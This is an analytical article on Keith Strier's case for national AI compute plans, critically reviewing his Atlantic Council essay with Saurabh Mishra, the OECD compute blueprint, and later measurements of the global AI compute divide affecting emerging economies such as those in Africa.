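# Keith Strier and NVIDIA's case for national AI computing capacity

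## Who Keith Strier is and what he asked governments to do

Keith Strier is a technology executive who has advised governments on artificial intelligence (AI) for most of the past decade, first as a consultant at the accounting and advisory firm EY, then at NVIDIA, the leading supplier of AI chips, and since September 2024 at NVIDIA's competitor AMD. Throughout his public work, he has argued that a country that plans for AI must also plan for the machines that run it. Many governments have published AI strategies, but Strier complains that they write at length about data and algorithms and take computing for granted.

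Strier made the case most fully in 2021 in *Computing to win*, an essay he wrote with the economist Saurabh Mishra for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They asked each government to write a national AI compute plan covering how much computing it needs for AI, how people will learn to use it, and how it will keep running in an emergency. Strier had given a shorter version in January of that year, in an interview for VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs*. He said a prime minister or president wants to know how much AI infrastructure the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough. He doubted that a leader without those answers could know whether the country was making the right investments.

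### What the terms mean

Strier (2021), in *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, defined "AI compute" as a specialised stack of processors, servers, storage, networking and software designed for AI work. The note set out the plan of a group he chaired at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy countries. The most important processor is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. It also suits AI because it does many simple calculations at the same time. GPUs are NVIDIA's main product, so when Strier told a government to count its AI compute, he was largely telling it to count NVIDIA's chips.

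These machines are used for training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model on new data, such as a hospital scan. Planners have to distinguish the two because a country may have plenty of capacity to run models that others trained but far too little to train a large one itself.

A government does not have to own the machines either. In a public cloud, customers rent computing over the internet from a commercial provider, which may be foreign and may keep its servers abroad. In his OECD note, Strier defined a sovereign cloud as a service that a state sponsors or subsidises for its citizens. In their essay, Mishra and Strier used the term for infrastructure that a government owns or controls. A subsidised service on a foreign company's servers would meet the first definition but might well fail the second. Strier recommended a mixture of public and sovereign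 clouds. He and Mishra called partnerships with public cloud companies complementary to domestic investment, and credited the public cloud with widening access to AI.

NVIDIA's idea of "sovereign AI" is broader. In *Building national AI capability*, an interview published by the consulting firm Capgemini, the interviewee answered a question about NVIDIA's role by saying that every country should be able to produce intelligence with its own data, infrastructure, workforce and business networks, rather than only consume what others produce. NVIDIA calls this infrastructure an AI factory, meaning a data centre built to train and run AI models.

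What Strier asked for in 2021 differs from sovereign AI in NVIDIA's sense. A government could do everything in the essay, including counting its machines and comparing them with its neighbours', and decide on the evidence that renting most of its capacity was good enough. It would then have a national AI compute plan without having sovereign AI as NVIDIA defines it.

Strier later made a broader argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a short text for the World Governments Summit, that a nation's gains from AI would depend on its domestic capacity to produce and consume it. He pointed out that only 31 of the 193 members of the United Nations had a supercomputer on the Top500 list, a public ranking of the world's fastest machines. He concluded that 80 percent of governments lacked the capacity to train a large AI model within their borders, and would have to import foreign models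 and pay royalties on them. The count gives a rough idea of which countries own big computers, but it is weak evidence of which can train large models. Owners choose whether to submit a machine to the Top500, and many company clusters never appear there. The ranking is also based on a test of scientific arithmetic, so a listed machine may be poorly suited to training a large model.

### From EY to AMD

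Strier came to government work through consulting. He has a degree in industrial and labour relations from Cornell and a law degree from New York University, and before EY he was Deloitte's first global chief digital officer. He joined EY in 2014, according to EY (2018), and in January 2018 EY named him its global and Americas leader for AI advisory services. VentureBeat's article credits him with five years as EY's global AI leader, which cannot be right if the post began in 2018. The figure probably covers his whole time at the firm.

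His best-documented client was Estonia, a country of about 1.3 million people with an unusually digital public administration. Siim Sikkut, the government's chief information officer, hired EY to help shape a national AI strategy. EY's *Welcome to e-stonia* describes three parallel tracks of work: helping to run the national AI taskforce, briefing it on policy and business developments elsewhere, and helping to choose a law firm to work on a legal framework for AI, which meant drafting the proposal and the bid invitations. In EY's account, Strier remarks that AI touches every part of government, from the courts to transport and energy, so a small state has to choose its priorities. BootstrapLabs' *Keith Strier*, a biography from his NVIDIA years, calls him the lead AI strategy adviser to Estonia's chief information officer and mentions a *Wall Street Journal* profile of that role in November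 2018.

There is much less evidence about Malta. The chapter list of a later podcast, Beyond CUDA's *Why the World Needs AMD for Sovereign AI*, includes a segment titled "Estonia & Malta AI strategies". The Maltese government launched its national strategy on 3 October 2019, but it is unclear how large a part Strier had in it.

None of the three Estonian tracks concerned chips or data centres, but there is some evidence that Strier worked on AI infrastructure before he joined NVIDIA, which sells computing capacity. In EY's 2018 announcement, he listed infrastructure among the AI services the firm was developing for clients. According to the description of *AI National Infrastructure and Strategy*, an AI in Business Podcast episode from his NVIDIA years, his EY work for governments included "the development of AI infrastructure, education, and overall strategy". His emphasis on compute as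 the neglected part of a national plan, which governments should start by measuring, does seem to date from his time at NVIDIA.

Strier moved to NVIDIA in 2019 or early 2020. Webit's *Keith Strier*, a speaker page for a 2019 event, still lists him as a senior partner at EY. By 30 April 2020 he had appeared on NVIDIA's podcast as the company's vice president for worldwide AI initiatives. NVIDIA dates AI Nations, the programme he led there, to 2019, so a move that year is a little more likely.

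The OECD created its group on AI compute in late 2020 to help countries understand, measure and compare their computing supply. Other accounts say the group began in early 2020 or in 2021, but the OECD's own date seems the safest. Strier signed the group's founding note as chair. The group was later named the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, and Strier co-chaired it with the British official Jennifer Tyldesley and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

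His company biographies give him generous credit for the results of this work. NVIDIA's *Keith Strier* describes him as "leading development of the first blueprint for building domestic compute capacity". That blueprint is the OECD's *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose foreword names the OECD Secretariat as the author, in consultation with the expert group. Strier influenced the blueprint, but its findings should be attributed to the OECD.

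In April 2022 the US Department of Commerce named Strier to the first National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president. Members were appointed for three years (US Department of Commerce, 2022), and in his first year Strier chaired the working group on international cooperation. He was still on the committee, representing NVIDIA, when NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024) came out. He also sat on a think tank of Australia's National AI Centre, where he was the only member from outside the country.

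On 4 September 2024, AMD announced that it had hired Strier as senior vice president for global AI markets. He continued with the same theme there, and in January 2026 AMD presented his session "AI as Infrastructure: A New Competitive Frontier for Nations" at CES, the Las Vegas technology fair.

### What AI Nations offered

Descriptions of NVIDIA's AI Nations programme changed over the years. The summary of the NVIDIA AI Podcast episode *NVIDIA's Keith Strier Talks AI Nations* (2020) describes the programme as helping government leaders "develop plans to implement AI", which is close to what a consultant does, and gives local start-ups and self-driving public transport as examples of where those plans might lead. *Keith Strier*, an OECD speaker page from his time as co-chair there, describes the programme in more commercial terms, as helping governments "acquire the AI infrastructure they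 need to realize their AI plans". In NVIDIA's later biography of Strier, the programme arranges public-private partnerships that help governments build sovereign AI. AMD, a rival of NVIDIA, credits him with building NVIDIA's "sovereign AI business".

The offer runs logically from the plan to the equipment for carrying it out, though none of these descriptions gives fixed stages or prices, and an actual engagement may well have begun at any point. If most national strategies leave out computing, as Mishra and Strier maintained, then helping a government write a better strategy also helps it see that it needs to buy computing equipment. An honest adviser who believed the argument would proceed in the same way, so the sequence alone is not enough to establish anyone's motives.

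NVIDIA's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* describes two common arrangements for national AI computing. Some countries buy and operate an AI cloud with a state-owned telephone company or utility. Others sponsor a local cloud company to provide a shared platform for public and private users. In both cases, the state backs a domestic operator that needs chips.

The podcast summaries are promotional copy by the publishers, so the VentureBeat interview is a better guide to Strier's own words from this period. In it he talked about inequality between countries. Researchers had recently described a growing compute divide between elite American universities, with their ties to big technology companies, and everyone else. Strier expected the same among countries: "This is all true on a national basis across the world." He also called state-owned AI clouds a growing trend in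 Asia, Europe and the Middle East, where governments were setting them up to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI.

### Adviser and seller

Throughout his NVIDIA years, Strier openly combined advising on public policy with responsibility for sales to governments. The OECD's *Keith Strier*, a biography for another of its events, describes him as in charge of "commercial business and strategic partnerships (AI Nations) with foreign governments", and the next sentence lists his advisory posts in the United States, at the OECD and in Australia. In AMD's announcement, chief executive Lisa Su presented his advisory work as a commercial asset, saying that his record as a "trusted advisor to countries and companies" put him in a unique position to speed up the adoption of AMD's products.

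Company people on such bodies are common. The American committee also had members from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, and a group on computing capacity could hardly do without people who know where the computers are. Clark, who was not selling chips, made much the same case for measurement to VentureBeat: without figures for electricity or oil, he said, it would be hard to build national or international policy around them. (He did come from OpenAI, a heavy user of compute, and so was not a complete outsider either.)

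The conflict of interest matters more for the last of Strier's three questions than for the first two. How much compute a country has, and how that compares with others, are factual questions, at least once people agree on what to count, so a wrong answer can be caught. Whether the country has *enough* depends on what it wants to do, what it could rent, and what else the money would buy. There is no neutral way to measure that, and a chip company earns more when the answer is no. Strier's move to AMD changed which company would gain from a government's purchase, but both companies earn less if a government decides it has enough.

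Strier's public record is fairly small. It includes the essay, the OECD note, the summit text, a co-written OECD blog post of November 2022 on AI and the environment, an Atlantic Council panel about the essay, and a handful of press and podcast interviews. Governments and NVIDIA have also published accounts of meetings he attended. These accounts are the main evidence for how AI Nations worked in practice, but both parties write them to make the meetings look successful. Anyone can check his claim about what national strategies leave out by reading the strategies, but finding out whether countries are actually short of machines requires a count by people who don't sell them.

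## The written case: a survey of national AI plans and the OECD framework

Mishra and Strier read forty national AI strategies and based *Computing to win* on what they found. The essay came out on 29 April 2021, according to the Atlantic Council's *Recent analysis* listing.

In the Atlantic Council essay, they write that AI may create trillions of dollars of new value within a decade, but that countries will not share it evenly and much will depend on how each government invests in computing. They think governments have neglected AI computing because the public cloud made ordinary computing so easy to rent that officials came to assume AI compute "will be there when we need it". That assumption may be wrong, because AI runs on more specialised machines. They therefore argue that a government should measure the computing capacity it has, work out what it needs and write a plan.

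The economic premise is the least well supported part of the case. Mishra and Strier give no figures linking a country's compute to its later growth, and in 2021 probably nobody could have. Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, told VentureBeat that once the OECD had a single measure of compute, economists could look for correlations between compute investment and things like income per head. The essay's closing claim that a complete AI strategy "forecasts" a nation's ability to compete is therefore a guess, though it may be a reasonable one.

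Their argument about cost is stronger. Their examples are AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, and GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Each took millions of dollars' worth of computing, which helps explain why a few big companies and elite universities dominate the research. They propose that the government set up a "national research cloud" for researchers elsewhere. But these examples are evidence of a divide within rich countries, and they extend it to a divide between countries mostly by analogy.

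They also overstate one piece of support. The essay says that participants at a 2019 Stanford workshop, which drew more than a hundred experts, "unanimously agreed" that growing computing power was improving AI while raising problems of efficiency and unequal distribution. *Measurement in AI Policy*, a paper on the workshop by Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), uses nearly the same words, but in a list of problems discussed at one of three breakout sessions.

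### What the word count can support

Governments published more than sixty national AI strategies between June 2017 and December 2020, averaging 65 pages. In the forty that Mishra and Strier surveyed for the Atlantic Council essay, the average plan had 23,202 words and the average section on compute had 269. That is about 1.2 percent of the plan, or roughly three-quarters of a page in a 65-page document.

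Mishra and Strier then describe the other 98.8 percent as "vision", which is wrong by their own account. They say these plans usually cover the transformation of older industries, AI education, public-sector adoption and principles for responsible AI, and much of that is as practical as a data centre.

They also single out France, Norway, India and Singapore for particularly comprehensive sections on infrastructure, so the length varied around the average of 269 words. If those four sections had run to 1,000 words each, the other thirty-six of the forty plans would average fewer than 190. The typical plan may therefore have had even less on compute than the average suggests, which helps their case. But they neither name the forty plans nor explain what they counted as a section on compute, so nobody can repeat the count. A plan that covered supercomputers in its research chapter might have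 been counted as having almost nothing on compute.

They compare the result to a national transport strategy with less than 2 percent of its recommendations on roads, bridges and highways. A transport strategy has to cover roads because governments build most of them, but it need hardly mention lorries, which hauliers buy for themselves. The comparison assumes that compute is more like the roads, which is the point in dispute. The essay does not establish this, and private companies build and rent out much of the world's AI compute.

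The larger difficulty is that a word count measures attention rather than spending or need, and the money for computing often sits in a programme outside the AI strategy. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which European countries share supercomputers, has a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to the OECD's blueprint. A participating country could have left computing out of its AI strategy and still had a stake in very large machines. South Korea announced a ten-year strategy for high-performance computing in May 2021, the month after the essay appeared. Mishra and Strier themselves mention that the United States, Europe, China and Japan are spending heavily in a race to build faster supercomputers. The OECD's list of possible indicators separates mentions of compute in AI plans from public spending on compute, which seems right.

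The OECD found that government computing programmes mostly served science in general, and that few national AI plans included any targeted effort to assess how much AI compute the country had or needed. This supports Perset's complaint to VentureBeat that some OECD members were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". It gives much less support to the claim, in the blurb for a panel on the essay quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Event recap*, that policymakers "must" put domestic AI compute into their "budget priorities", because a government that took a proper inventory might find it was already spending enough.

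### Three questions and one data centre

In his OECD note, Strier acknowledges that his three questions about national AI computing capacity are hard to answer: how much a country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough.

There is no agreed unit for measuring a country's AI computing capacity. One could add up the performance of every AI system in the country, but the standard tests measure performance under narrow conditions that may not suit all the machines. One could also sort systems into classes, with the largest as "leadership-class", and count the systems in each. This is cruder but easier for a minister to follow. Strier also considered a composite score built from several inputs.

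The group also has to decide what to count. Strier cited a prediction that 80 percent of AI compute would move within a few years to the "edge", meaning phones, cameras, vehicles and other devices outside data centres. He proposed leaving these devices out at first because counting trillions of them was impractical. VentureBeat reported that the group would also exclude military computing and public cloud services such as those of Amazon and Microsoft, and would begin with data centres and supercomputers owned by government agencies. That is a sensible place to start, since governments can look up what they own. But a country whose businesses rent all their computing would appear to have almost none, and its government might then buy machines to fill a gap created by the counting method. Strier's note is less categorical about excluding the public cloud. He thought the OECD could still record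 how far each country relied on it, even if it could not measure the capacity.

Strier wrote that there was no consensus on whether compute counts as domestic if a foreign company owns and operates it, or if it is located in another country. A hypothetical example shows how much the definition can affect a country's total. Suppose a country has 2,000 AI chips in a government supercomputer, and its businesses and universities use 3,000 of the 10,000 chips in one other data centre. That data centre could be inside the country but owned by a foreign company, or abroad but owned by a company from the country.

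| What counts as domestic | Inside the country, foreign owner | Abroad, domestic owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chips inside the country | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips that domestic bodies own | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Chips that are both inside the country and domestically owned | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips that domestic users actually use | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A country can truthfully report 2,000 chips or 12,000 under different counting rules. The best count depends on its purpose. An electricity planner needs to know how many chips are inside the country, while a minister worried about being cut off will care more about who owns them. The number of chips people use is probably the best guide to research output. When countries use different rules, they can count the same chips twice. If the host country counts by location and the owner's country counts by ownership, both will claim the same 10,000 chips.

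In December 2020 the state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco made a deal with Google Cloud that could bring AI cloud services to Saudi businesses. VentureBeat cited it as an example of what the group would have to decide how to count. Two years later the OECD still left policymakers to define "domestic", though it suggested that compute could be "sovereign" if it is subject to domestic laws and regulations. A foreign company's data centre inside the country might well meet that condition, which is much less demanding than NVIDIA's 2024 definition of sovereign AI.

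Comparing countries raises all these problems and some new ones. It is hard to say how much of a shared European supercomputer belongs to Slovenia. Even where a public list exists, the ranking depends on whether one counts machines or adds up their performance. The OECD reports that China had 32 percent of the supercomputers on the November 2022 Top500 list and the United States had 25 percent, but the United States had 44 percent of the total measured performance and China had 11 percent. Total performance can mislead too, because ten smaller machines cannot do the work of one machine with the same total.

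Strier's note lists eight possible aims against which a country could judge whether it has enough AI computing capacity, including economic growth, national science, faster responses to natural disasters and attracting start-ups. Training large language models requires very different capacity from spotting floods early, so how much is enough depends on the aim, even within one country.

The UK government (2025) has since attempted an answer in an evidence annex on compute, which used modelling by the consultancy McKinsey to project that the country's demand for AI compute would grow from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to as much as 13.6 gigawatts in 2035. (Gigawatts measure the machines' electrical load, so there is no need to agree on a chip count.) Without intervention, the country could be 5 gigawatts short by 2030. Officials warn that the projections are uncertain and do not represent a final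 view of government. They also point out that training can usually tolerate the delay of using data centres overseas. Britain could therefore perhaps cover part of a shortfall by renting abroad, although the officials argue that health, defence and some other sensitive work has to stay in the country.

The measurement problem remains unsolved. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, later counted the public cloud regions that the group had planned to leave out. But the OECD itself says the paper's method shows which types of chip are available in a place, not how many.

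### From the essay to the OECD's blueprint

The OECD released its blueprint on 28 February 2023. The blueprint clearly draws on Strier's earlier texts, repeating the three questions, the essay's headings of capacity, effectiveness and resilience, and the phrase "policy blind-spot". Parts of its discussion of "domestic" compute follow his note almost word for word.

Even so, Celine Caira of the OECD led the drafting, according to the document's acknowledgements, with a contribution from Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and input from Perset. Strier still co-chaired the expert group with Jack Clark and Tamsin Heath, a British official who had replaced her compatriot Jennifer Tyldesley. The group's members included academics, officials from more than a dozen governments, and employees of Intel, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM. A second person from NVIDIA,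 who worked in business development, was also a member.

Mishra and Strier use "capacity" to mean everything from the public cloud and company data centres to a single workstation. They suggest that the on-board computers of self-driving trucks parked overnight could together form a "virtual" supercomputer. Under the OECD's procedure, a government takes stock of current supply and demand, forecasts both, and then keeps monitoring them. To assess demand, it has to ask who uses AI compute, in which industries, and whether for training or inference.

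The blueprint also makes a distinction that the essay does not. A country can "scale up" by buying a few very large systems to train the most complex models, or "scale out" with many smaller systems so that more students and researchers get access. The OECD cites Thailand and Indonesia as examples of scaling out, with government support for small clusters in several universities. The distinction is more useful to a planner than a national total, because two countries with equal totals could have made opposite choices.

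Mishra and Strier are most candid about effectiveness. They say that if a nation acquires enough compute but lacks the skills to use it, more public investment may bring no more public benefit. Their suggestions include science education, mid-career retraining, open data policies and hackathons. The OECD also covers skills, and adds law, research, and the cost and terms of access. It proposes tracking how much of a cluster's capacity people use for AI, which would reveal idle machines fairly quickly.

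The blueprint reports preliminary results from a survey the expert group ran in March and April 2022. Of the 78 people who answered a question about measurement, 27 percent said their organisation measured its AI compute, 22 percent said it used some metrics irregularly, 31 percent said it had none and 20 percent did not know. So the ignorance Strier found in governments also existed in the organisations that run the machines. Of the 77 who answered a question about access, 52 percent reported difficulty getting enough compute.

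The survey is too small and lopsided to support conclusions about nations. About a quarter of the 118 respondents came from the United States and 2 percent, or two or three people, from Africa. Still, of the 108 people who answered the question about obstacles, 44 percent named cost as a top barrier, 20 percent expertise and only 13 percent availability. If that pattern held more widely, many users would gain more from subsidised cloud time or training than from a new national data centre.

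The essay includes both rented and domestic computing and doesn't rule that out, and the OECD says the best approach depends on the country. Its sample advice for an emerging economy with few data centres includes working out how to use the global supply of compute. It also raises the possibility of subsidising powerful laptops for students and researchers. This advice is more moderate than one might expect from a process that a chip company's vice president helped lead, but it does little harm to NVIDIA's sales because cloud companies also buy its chips.

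In the essay, resilience means that important public work can continue through an interruption. Mishra and Strier want each country to have a continuity plan and possibly a strategic reserve of compute, and they ask governments to monitor the carbon emissions of large machines. The OECD also considers cyberattacks on data centres, weak electricity grids, fragile chip supply chains, and water and mineral use. It asks, for instance, whether the national grid could support the machines a country plans to buy, since a government that didn't check could end up with chips it cannot power.

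In 2023 the OECD said that no country had a targeted plan for national AI compute capacity. The UK government has since published one, the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which commits up to £2 billion by 2030 and aims to expand the country's public AI computing resource twentyfold. It combines purpose-built supercomputers with cloud services, sets up national centres to train users, and calls for a range of suppliers so that Britain does not depend too much on one. The plan is close to what Mishra and Strier had asked for, although this does not show that their essay influenced it.

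### Which risks the texts leave out

The risks described in these documents are having too little compute, sharing it unfairly, losing access to it, and causing too much environmental harm by running it. The essay, Strier's note and the blueprint don't discuss people using AI to do harm, or the possibility of losing control of advanced AI systems. The essay and the blueprint mention "trustworthy AI", mostly in connection with education. On the law, the OECD asks whether the rules suit an innovation economy and whether they create red tape.

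Mishra, at least, knew about the other risks, since he and his colleagues had listed threats from deployed AI among six central problems of measurement in their workshop paper, giving deepfake videos, autonomous weapons and surveillance as examples. The essay probably omits these risks because he and Strier were writing about economic competition, but the omission limits their plan. A government could also use an inventory of large computing clusters to identify who can train the most powerful models, and so whom it might need to supervise. The three questions don't cover who will use the compute or for what.

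## Measurements of the computing gap and what they mean for emerging economies

When Strier told VentureBeat in January 2021 that the compute divide between elite universities and other universities would recur between nations, he had no international count to support this. Researchers have since produced several. A 2025 *New York Times* article by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, republished by the NZ Herald, connects the two divides. Citing a survey of large supercomputers, it reports that Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies AI, has more computing power than all the African-owned facilities in Africa combined.

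### Counting cloud regions

Many of the later figures come from Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Jay Hawkins, a team based mainly at Oxford. Companies and governments often disclose little about their AI data centres, so the team used information that cloud providers have to show their customers. Providers divide their services into regions, each a cluster of large connected data centres, and list the types of chip each region offers. The researchers went through the providers' websites and customer interfaces and counted the regions with AI chips in each country. In their first mapping study, they argued that location matters politically because a state hosting AI compute is probably better placed to impose its rules on AI systems.

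The October 2025 OECD working paper by Lehdonvirta and colleagues turned this into a method that governments can repeat, covering nine providers that account for over 70 percent of world spending on public cloud. But the country results in *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD's summary of the paper, come from a smaller 2023 pilot, which found 187 cloud regions run by six providers in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. That leaves 21 of the OECD's 38 members with no AI chips in any region the pilot covered, which suggests that many rich countries manage without a big provider's AI chips within their borders.

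The often-quoted figure of 32 countries, reported by the *New York Times*, comes from data that the team collected at the end of 2024 and analysed in a different paper. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the figures in that paper show that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips, and that these 132 were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had chips only for inference. The list included only one African country, South Africa, and one South American country, Brazil.

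*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three things a government might mean by control: how much AI compute is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies make the chips. The gap between location and ownership is large.

| | AI cloud regions located there | AI cloud regions its companies operate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
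| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union | 27 | 6 (all European companies) |
| Everywhere else | 57 | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the method, since all nine providers were American, Chinese or European. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local companies may add meaningfully to their home markets. Satariano and Mozur drew partly on this research for their claim that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centres that others use for AI work, so that figure may be somewhat too high. Most of the chips came from NVIDIA, even in the regions that Chinese companies ran abroad.

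The OECD has since automated the count. Its software queries the providers' systems for each "availability zone", a smaller unit than a region, and the OECD sorts the chips into four tiers. The top tier can train models, the second can fine-tune them (adapt an existing model with further training), the third can only run them, and the fourth is not useful for AI. The OECD rates each zone by its best chip, so a zone with a few A100 chips, which NVIDIA released in 2020, gets the same rating as one with thousands of the newest chips. The automated version covers seven providers but does not yet include Huawei. This is a significant gap for Africa, where Huawei already has data centres and is discussing AI chips with policymakers.

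### What the counts settle

The Oxford and OECD figures confirm Strier's claim that a divide exists between nations. The big commercial AI clouds have their machines in a small minority of the world's countries, and many of those countries do not own the machines they host.

The size of the gap remains unclear because each region counts once, whether it has two hundred AI chips or two hundred thousand. American regions are probably much larger on average than South Africa's, so the count may well understate the difference. The rise from 187 regions in the pilot to 225 at the end of 2024 doesn't establish a trend, because the team added three providers in between. A country missing from the map can still have AI compute if its researchers rent it abroad or if it has a government supercomputer, which these methods leave out.

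The Tony Blair Institute's earlier *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) tried to measure the quantity of computing capacity. It compared 67 countries, using data from the research firm Omdia, and reported that Europe and North America had 60 percent of the world's installed servers and 17 percent of its people. That is about seven times as many servers per person as in the rest of the world. However, the count includes servers of all kinds, many of which do no AI work.

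The institute called the divide "stark and growing", and the best evidence that it is growing is what companies are building. The institute counted about 5,800 megawatts of data centres due in the United States over three years, more than the combined known plans of every other country in the study except China. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports that a year later, in September 2025, the United States still had about three-quarters of the 23 gigawatts under construction worldwide. The gap in total capacity is therefore very likely widening, even without a proper series of measurements.

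Brookings also puts Africa and Latin America together at 3 percent of world AI compute capacity, although they have about a quarter of the world's people. It still counts 32 countries with AI data centres, a figure that was becoming outdated by June 2026. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recorded more new sovereign AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Announced projects may take years to open, or never open, but the next full count should include more countries.

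None of these measurements shows that a country without its own AI data centre grows more slowly or does worse research as a result. That part of the case depends on other evidence, and much of the best available evidence comes from Africa.

### What scarcity does to researchers, talent and languages

The most quoted figure for Africa is that only 5 percent of its AI practitioners have the computing power they need. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Train*, trace it to an article by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) with Zindi, a platform for AI competitions, and the non-profit Alliance4AI. The figure is based on the computing habits of up to 11,000 data scientists on Zindi. The other 95 percent relied on Google Colab, a cloud service that offers a few free hours a week on older chips and sells time on better ones.

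The 5 percent figure is good evidence that most people on Zindi work with very little computing power, but weaker evidence about Africa as a whole. Many people who enter online competitions are students and hobbyists, and without the same figure for a European or American platform, it is hard to know how unusual 5 percent is. Zindi and Alliance4AI also both want more chips in Africa, although they are in a good position to know what people there have access to.

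*Africa's first 'AI factory' could be a breakthrough for the continent*, a 2025 CNN report by Lewis, cites an estimate that a GPU in Kenya costs 75 percent of the country's annual output per person, a share 31 times as high as in Germany. Kenya's output per person is about $2,000, so the estimate must refer to an ordinary card costing around $1,500. One of NVIDIA's most powerful chips costs up to $40,000, or about twenty times Kenya's annual output per person.

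Renting computing capacity avoids the purchase price but has other obstacles, which Manouan and colleagues describe. Cloud companies generally want an international bank card, and in 2021 only 4.2 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Many people pay by mobile phone instead, which the big providers barely support. Prices are in dollars, so a fall in the Nigerian naira raises a Lagos start-up's bill in naira. Distance also adds some delay. The median round trip for signals to two major American clouds is 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. This can matter for a voice assistant, though it hardly affects model training.

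Manouan and colleagues report up to 35 public supercomputers in 11 African countries, mostly suited to traditional scientific work such as weather forecasting. Senegal's Taouey has 48 of NVIDIA's V100 chips, a 2017 model that the OECD places in its second tier. Manouan and colleagues compare Taouey's 0.54 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) with 72 to 144 petaflops for a single new NVIDIA server with eight chips. This comparison exaggerates the gap because NVIDIA's figures are for much less precise arithmetic. Going by the chips' specifications for the same type of AI calculation, the server is closer to three times as fast as Taouey.

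The claim about lost talent rests mostly on testimony. Nicolás Wolovick, who runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing hubs in a converted university room, told the *New York Times* that he keeps losing his best students to the United States and Europe, where GPUs are easier to get. Salaries are also higher there, and nobody seems to have measured how many students would stay if only their access to GPUs improved.

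Satariano and Mozur point out that the most used AI systems work best in English and Chinese, the languages of the countries with the most compute. But there is also far more English and Chinese text to train on, and Lewis attributes the poor coverage of African languages to a lack of data. Small models can partly get round the shortage of compute. InkubaLM, a compact South African model, covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and Zulu without competing with the largest systems. The group GalsenAI built a speech model for Wolof, a language of Senegal, using computing time donated by a start-up. The group depended on that donation even though the amount of computing time was evidently small enough for a start-up to give away.

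### The US advisory committee's proposals

Strier could raise this problem with the American government when he chaired the advisory committee's working group on international cooperation. The committee's first annual report, NAIAC (2023), recommended that the United States consider an accord or summits on AI, particularly in the Global South and the Asia-Pacific region. It also proposed an international AI research institute, with at least $60 million from Congress over five years. The founding members would be allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain, and the institute would then develop a way for emerging economies to take part.

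In August 2023 NAIAC added a recommendation on emerging economies. The committee asked the government to make sure that global AI summits include representatives of those countries or, where that was impossible, to approach the countries directly. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the committee had rearranged its working groups by then, so it is unclear what part Strier had in the recommendation. The committee made both sets of proposals as a whole.

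The research institute might have given some scientists in poorer countries access to shared machines, but otherwise the committee offered those countries only the chance to take part in meetings. It was more practical about the computing gap at home, where it supported a national research resource to supply computing and data to students, small businesses and others who could not afford them.

### Renting, sharing or building

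In the Carnegie India podcast *An African Perspective for Building AI for Global South*, Singh and Ononiwu (2026) discuss what a government in sub-Saharan Africa should invest in. Raymond Ononiwu, whose company Horus Labs is building AI infrastructure in Rwanda, would start with a problem the country wants to solve and would ignore prestige projects with no clear use. He thinks most countries can leave training the largest models to others, but need enough local capacity to run models and perhaps fine-tune small ones.

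If Ononiwu is right, Strier's later complaint that 80 percent of governments could not train a large model at home matters much less than whether a country's clinics and farmers can use one. Ononiwu builds infrastructure for African users, so he has a commercial interest too, but his advice is reasonably consistent with the 2021 essay, which also recommended working out needs before buying.

Ononiwu puts reliable, clean power near the top of his list. The Tony Blair Institute reported an average of 87 blackouts a year in sub-Saharan African countries, compared with one in North America. Ononiwu estimates that a single rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips costs about $4 million, and it generates no revenue while the power is off. Cheap electricity alone is not enough. He gives Ethiopia's price as 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8 or 9 in Virginia, the centre of the American data centre industry,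 but Ethiopia has only one national fibre carrier, so it has little protection if the connection fails.

Countries that cannot keep a large machine busy could share one. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing already gives researchers across southern Africa access to its computers. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026), the report of a policy dialogue on emerging economies, recommends regional cooperation and pooled compute to close the funding gap. Within India, the government subsidises access to a shared pool of about 18,000 GPUs for start-ups and researchers.

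Governments want their own computing capacity partly out of concern for sovereignty, and the same concern makes it harder for countries to pool that capacity. Some African countries require certain data to stay within their borders, so a hospital in one may be unable to send its records to a shared centre in another. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection took almost ten years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed to take effect.

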